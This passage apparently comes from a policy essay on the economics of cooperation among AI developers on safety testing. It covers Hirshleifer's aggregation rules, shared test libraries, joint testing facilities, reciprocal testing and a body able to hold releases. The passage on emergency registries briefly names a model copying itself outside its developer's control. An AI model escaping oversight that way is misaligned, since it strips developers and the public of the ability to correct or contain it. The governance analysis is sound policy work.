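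The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that this temptation varies with the way individual efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules, which Barrett later used to analyse cooperation between states. Suppose five parties make efforts of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 1:

| Rule | How to calculate the result | Result | Result if the last party raises its effort from 1 to 3 | Barrett's example |
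|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best effort | The largest contribution | 10 | 10 | Inventing a vaccine |
| Sum of efforts | All contributions added together | 29 | 31 | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions |
| Weakest effort | The smallest contribution | 1 | 3 | Eradicating a disease |

Hirshleifer concluded that people shirk least under the weakest-effort rule and most under the best-effort rule. For example, if each family in a village maintains one stretch of a sea wall, a family that neglects its stretch floods its own house along with everyone else's. But if one good wall anywhere would protect the whole village, each family can wait for another to build it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer found the same pattern when they had people play games based on the three rules.

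This is encouraging only if everyone wants the shared protection and can afford their part of it. Smallpox eradication depended on the country that did the least, and some poor countries could not pay for their part. The campaign nearly failed, although Barrett calculates that its benefits were worth 459 times the international aid spent on it. The affected countries spent about twice the amount of that aid themselves, so the benefits were roughly 150 times the total spending.

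**A test library** mostly follows the best-effort rule. If one team writes a good test for dangerous biological knowledge, every developer can use it. A company will write the test alone if its own benefit exceeds the cost. Anthropic has already given away its Petri testing tool. More expensive tests may need joint funding. Barrett's example is CERN, the European physics laboratory, which no member would likely have built alone.

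Unlike vaccines, tests lose their usefulness once they leak into training data. A test library may therefore have to restrict access, which would make it what economists call a club good, something members can share freely but outsiders cannot use.

When developers pool incident data, each one's reports add to what the others know, and the pool is still useful if one company stays out. Some reports are more valuable than others, though. The first report of a jailbreak may let every member fix the problem, but a tenth adds little.

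**Restraint on release** comes closest to the weakest-effort rule. If four developers hold back a model that could help a novice make a virus and the fifth releases one, the other four's restraint does little to protect the public. The least careful company can also lower the standards of the rest. Mengesha points out that Anthropic's approach allowed it to relax required safeguards if another developer reached the same ability level without them.

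The weakest-effort rule does not fit every release. For cyberattacks, the number of capable models and the price of using them may matter, so each developer that waits could reduce the harm a little. A developer with a clear lead can also delay a dangerous ability on its own, but only until the next company catches up, so a four-month lead allows a delay of at most about four months.

People also disagree about whether restraint is good. Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, criticised Barrett for stretching the idea of a public good to cover aims that many people do not share, such as a ban on genetic enhancement. Almost everyone wanted to eradicate smallpox, but someone who thinks that AI's dangers are exaggerated, or that a delay would mainly help China, will see a joint delay as harmful. Hirshleifer's result gives no reason to expect that person to cooperate.

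### What a shared facility would save and risk

A joint testing facility could save developers money, but the saving would probably rarely decide whether they joined. Suppose five developers each spend $20 million a year on safety tests, and one shared facility could do the same work for $50 million in total. Each would pay $10 million and save $10 million.

Now suppose the facility finds serious faults that a developer would have missed or ignored on its own. Each such finding delays a model and costs the developer $300 million. Joining pays only if

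*annual saving ≥ added chance of an adverse finding × cost of the finding*

With these figures, the developer breaks even if joining the facility raises its chance of an adverse finding by 10 ÷ 300, or about 3.3 percentage points a year. If it expects more than one extra adverse finding every 30 years, it saves money by staying out. Joining would therefore be attractive on cost alone only if the facility found almost no new faults.

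The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Annual saving ($ million) | Net cost of an adverse finding ($ million) | Break-even added chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 300 | 3.3% |
| The facility costs $75 million | 5 | 300 | 1.7% |
| Each developer also keeps half its own tests | 0 | 300 | 0% |
| A shorter delay costs $100 million | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| The finding avoids $150 million in later liability | 10 | 150 | 6.7% |
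| The finding avoids $300 million or more in later liability | 10 | 0 or less | Joining always pays |
| Plaintiffs use the report in court, at a cost of $100 million | 10 | 400 | 2.5% |

The case in the third row is probably the most realistic, because few developers would close their own testing teams, which they need to test models throughout training. A shared facility would then add a second check without saving money, and its supporters would have to justify it on safety grounds.

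Liability can change a developer's decision about joint testing more than efficiency can. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to want faults found early. But courts cannot collect more than a company owns, so, as Askell and colleagues note, companies may give too little weight to the largest disasters, which are the main focus of joint testing.

Rivalry adds another problem, because customers can switch developers when a model is delayed. Suppose a delay costs one developer $300 million, of which $200 million is business that moves to the other four, at $50 million each. If all five join the facility and each has a 5 per cent chance of an adverse finding, each saves $10 million and expects to lose $15 million from its own findings and gain $10 million from its rivals' findings. Each is then $5 million better off than without the facility.

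A developer that stays out while the other four join gains $10 million rather than $5 million. It gives up the $10 million saving but avoids the $15 million loss, and it still expects $10 million of business from its rivals' delays. The remaining four have to split the facility's cost, which leaves them no better off than before it opened and gives them even less reason to stay. All five would benefit if they all joined, but each would rather leave it to the others, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios uses the same term for the pressure on AI companies not to slow down alone.

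**Developers with different risks.** The company that most needs testing can have the strongest reason to refuse it. In the simpler example, where customers don't switch, suppose four careful developers each have an added chance of 1 per cent and a careless one has 10 per cent. Each careful developer gains $7 million by joining, while the careless one loses $20 million.

The four careful developers together gain $28 million, so they could pay the careless one $20 million and satisfy the participation condition. But this would reward a company for having dangerous models. Making it more expensive to stay out would be better. If large customers insisted on a report from the facility, and the careless developer stood to lose more than $20 million in sales without one, it would join without a payment.

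### A shared test library

Developers and government institutes could give tests to an independent team, which would check them, replace those that had leaked and publish rules for scoring. Developers would run most of the tests themselves. The team would keep some tests secret and run those on its own computers.

Among the four levels of authority, this corresponds to adopting common methods. Each developer decides which models to test and what to do about a bad result, so joining is unlikely to cause a $300 million delay. The library also still works if a developer refuses to take part, because it depends on its best contributors. The nearest European equivalents are the technology alliances COOPANS and iTEC.

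Sharing the tests themselves carries some danger. Blomquist and colleagues warn that safety work can be hard to separate from work that makes AI more capable. A realistic test of hacking skill, for example, could also serve as a training exercise. The library would need to share its most sensitive tests only with vetted users.

A developer could still use the library and ignore the results, so membership would not be evidence that a model is safe. The main benefit would be comparable results, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not get when they tested each other's models in 2025. The library could be judged by whether two teams testing the same model get similar scores. It is the easiest of the three designs to start and probably the best use of a voluntary agreement.

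### Reciprocal testing under a fixed protocol

Developers could also test each other's models at regular intervals. A written protocol would make this more dependable than the 2025 exercise. It would specify which models each company submits, what access the tester gets, how many times the tester runs each test and when it may publish. It would also bar both sides from withdrawing access during a round over a commercial dispute.

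Reciprocity itself helps enforce the agreement, because if one company withholds a model, its partner can do the same, much like the two countries on the lake. This works best in pairs. Five developers form 10 pairs, so testing one another would take 20 examinations per round, compared with five at a shared facility.

The threat of retaliation depends on how long the companies expect shared testing to continue. Suppose each round is worth $5 million to a developer, and it could save $30 million by hiding a problem with its current model. Honesty pays only if the developer expects at least six more rounds. At two rounds a year, that means relying on the agreement for three years, which is a long time for AI companies.

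Both partners might also be lenient, because a company that writes a harsh report risks receiving one in return, and mild reports help both companies sell their models. The protocol should therefore let a third party, such as the UK AI Security Institute, repeat a random sample of the tests and publish any large differences from the partners' results.

Even with that protection, developers would be reluctant to give a competitor full access to an unreleased model. Reciprocal testing is therefore a poor basis for deciding what may be released. It is most useful for models already on sale, and for finding the kinds of fault a company's own testers tend to overlook.

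### A common body that can hold a release

A common body could test every leading model and block the release of any that failed. Developers would give up control over when to release a model, the decision that matters most to them. The nearest equivalent in European airspace is the departure slot assigned by the Network Manager. Airlines accept these slots partly because most delays are short and all airlines queue under the same rules. But a developer whose model failed could lose months of sales while its rivals kept selling.

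The body could limit that loss. If a hold could last no more than 30 days and cost the developer $50 million, the break-even chance of an adverse finding in the original example would rise from 3.3 to 20 per cent. The rules could also state the grounds for a hold before testing begins and let the developer appeal to experts who do not work for a competitor. If the fault remained after 30 days, a government would have to decide what to do next.

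A short hold still would not bring in a developer that objected to the whole idea, and the overall result depends on the weakest effort. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, gave countries a reason to join by restricting members' trade with those that stayed out. Barrett adds that richer countries paid poorer ones for the extra cost of complying. A country or bloc with a large market could similarly refuse to admit models that had skipped the tests.

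Anomaly observes that the ozone treaty was also relatively cheap to comply with, because industry had affordable substitutes for the banned chemicals. This limits the comparison, because an AI developer has only a partial substitute. It can keep selling its previous model during a hold, but the longer the hold lasts, the more customers will prefer a competitor's newer one.

A voluntary version of this body would probably set its standards low enough for every important member to accept, as governments did with the cost target for their national providers in 2014. It would also face legal risk, because an agreement among developers to hold releases could be treated as a joint restriction on sales. A body with real power to hold releases therefore needs the backing of a law like the one Amodei has proposed.

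Developers could prepare for such a body before a law exists. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and governments would state in advance how they would respond to emergencies, such as a model that copied itself outside its developer's control. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act as promised. The registry could not stop a release, but each company would have a better idea of what the others would do. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the employees' letter. He thought the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary.

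### Objections to the comparison

One case cannot show how often this kind of cooperation fails, and an AI standards body will not necessarily stall because functional airspace blocks did. But the European case does allow a comparison, because the same governments accepted common billing and central flow management and rejected common control centres. General distrust of Brussels cannot explain the difference, since it would have applied to all three. What each government stood to lose explains it much better.

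These observations are not independent, since the same ministries and providers appear in all of them. The smallpox campaign and the Montreal Protocol fit the same explanation, but Barrett chose them to illustrate a theory. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to compare many attempts at cooperation, including some among competing companies, and record who stood to lose in each before looking at the outcome.

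The objection that states are unlike companies is right about sovereignty. A government may refuse to give up control of its airspace at any price, while a company's owners will usually give up control for enough money. Compensation should therefore work better among developers than among states. But France and Germany will still border each other in 20 years, while a company can change owners, run out of money or move its work abroad, so developers' promises may be less durable.

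The argument about gains and losses applies to any party, sovereign or not, that can refuse and cares about its own position. That includes AI developers as well as ministries. But companies also care about other things. Askell and colleagues treat purely profit-seeking developers as a worst case, and warn that assuming the worst about companies can help to bring it about. A developer whose leaders want to know about dangerous faults might join the shared facility even if its added chance of an adverse finding were well above 3.3 per cent.
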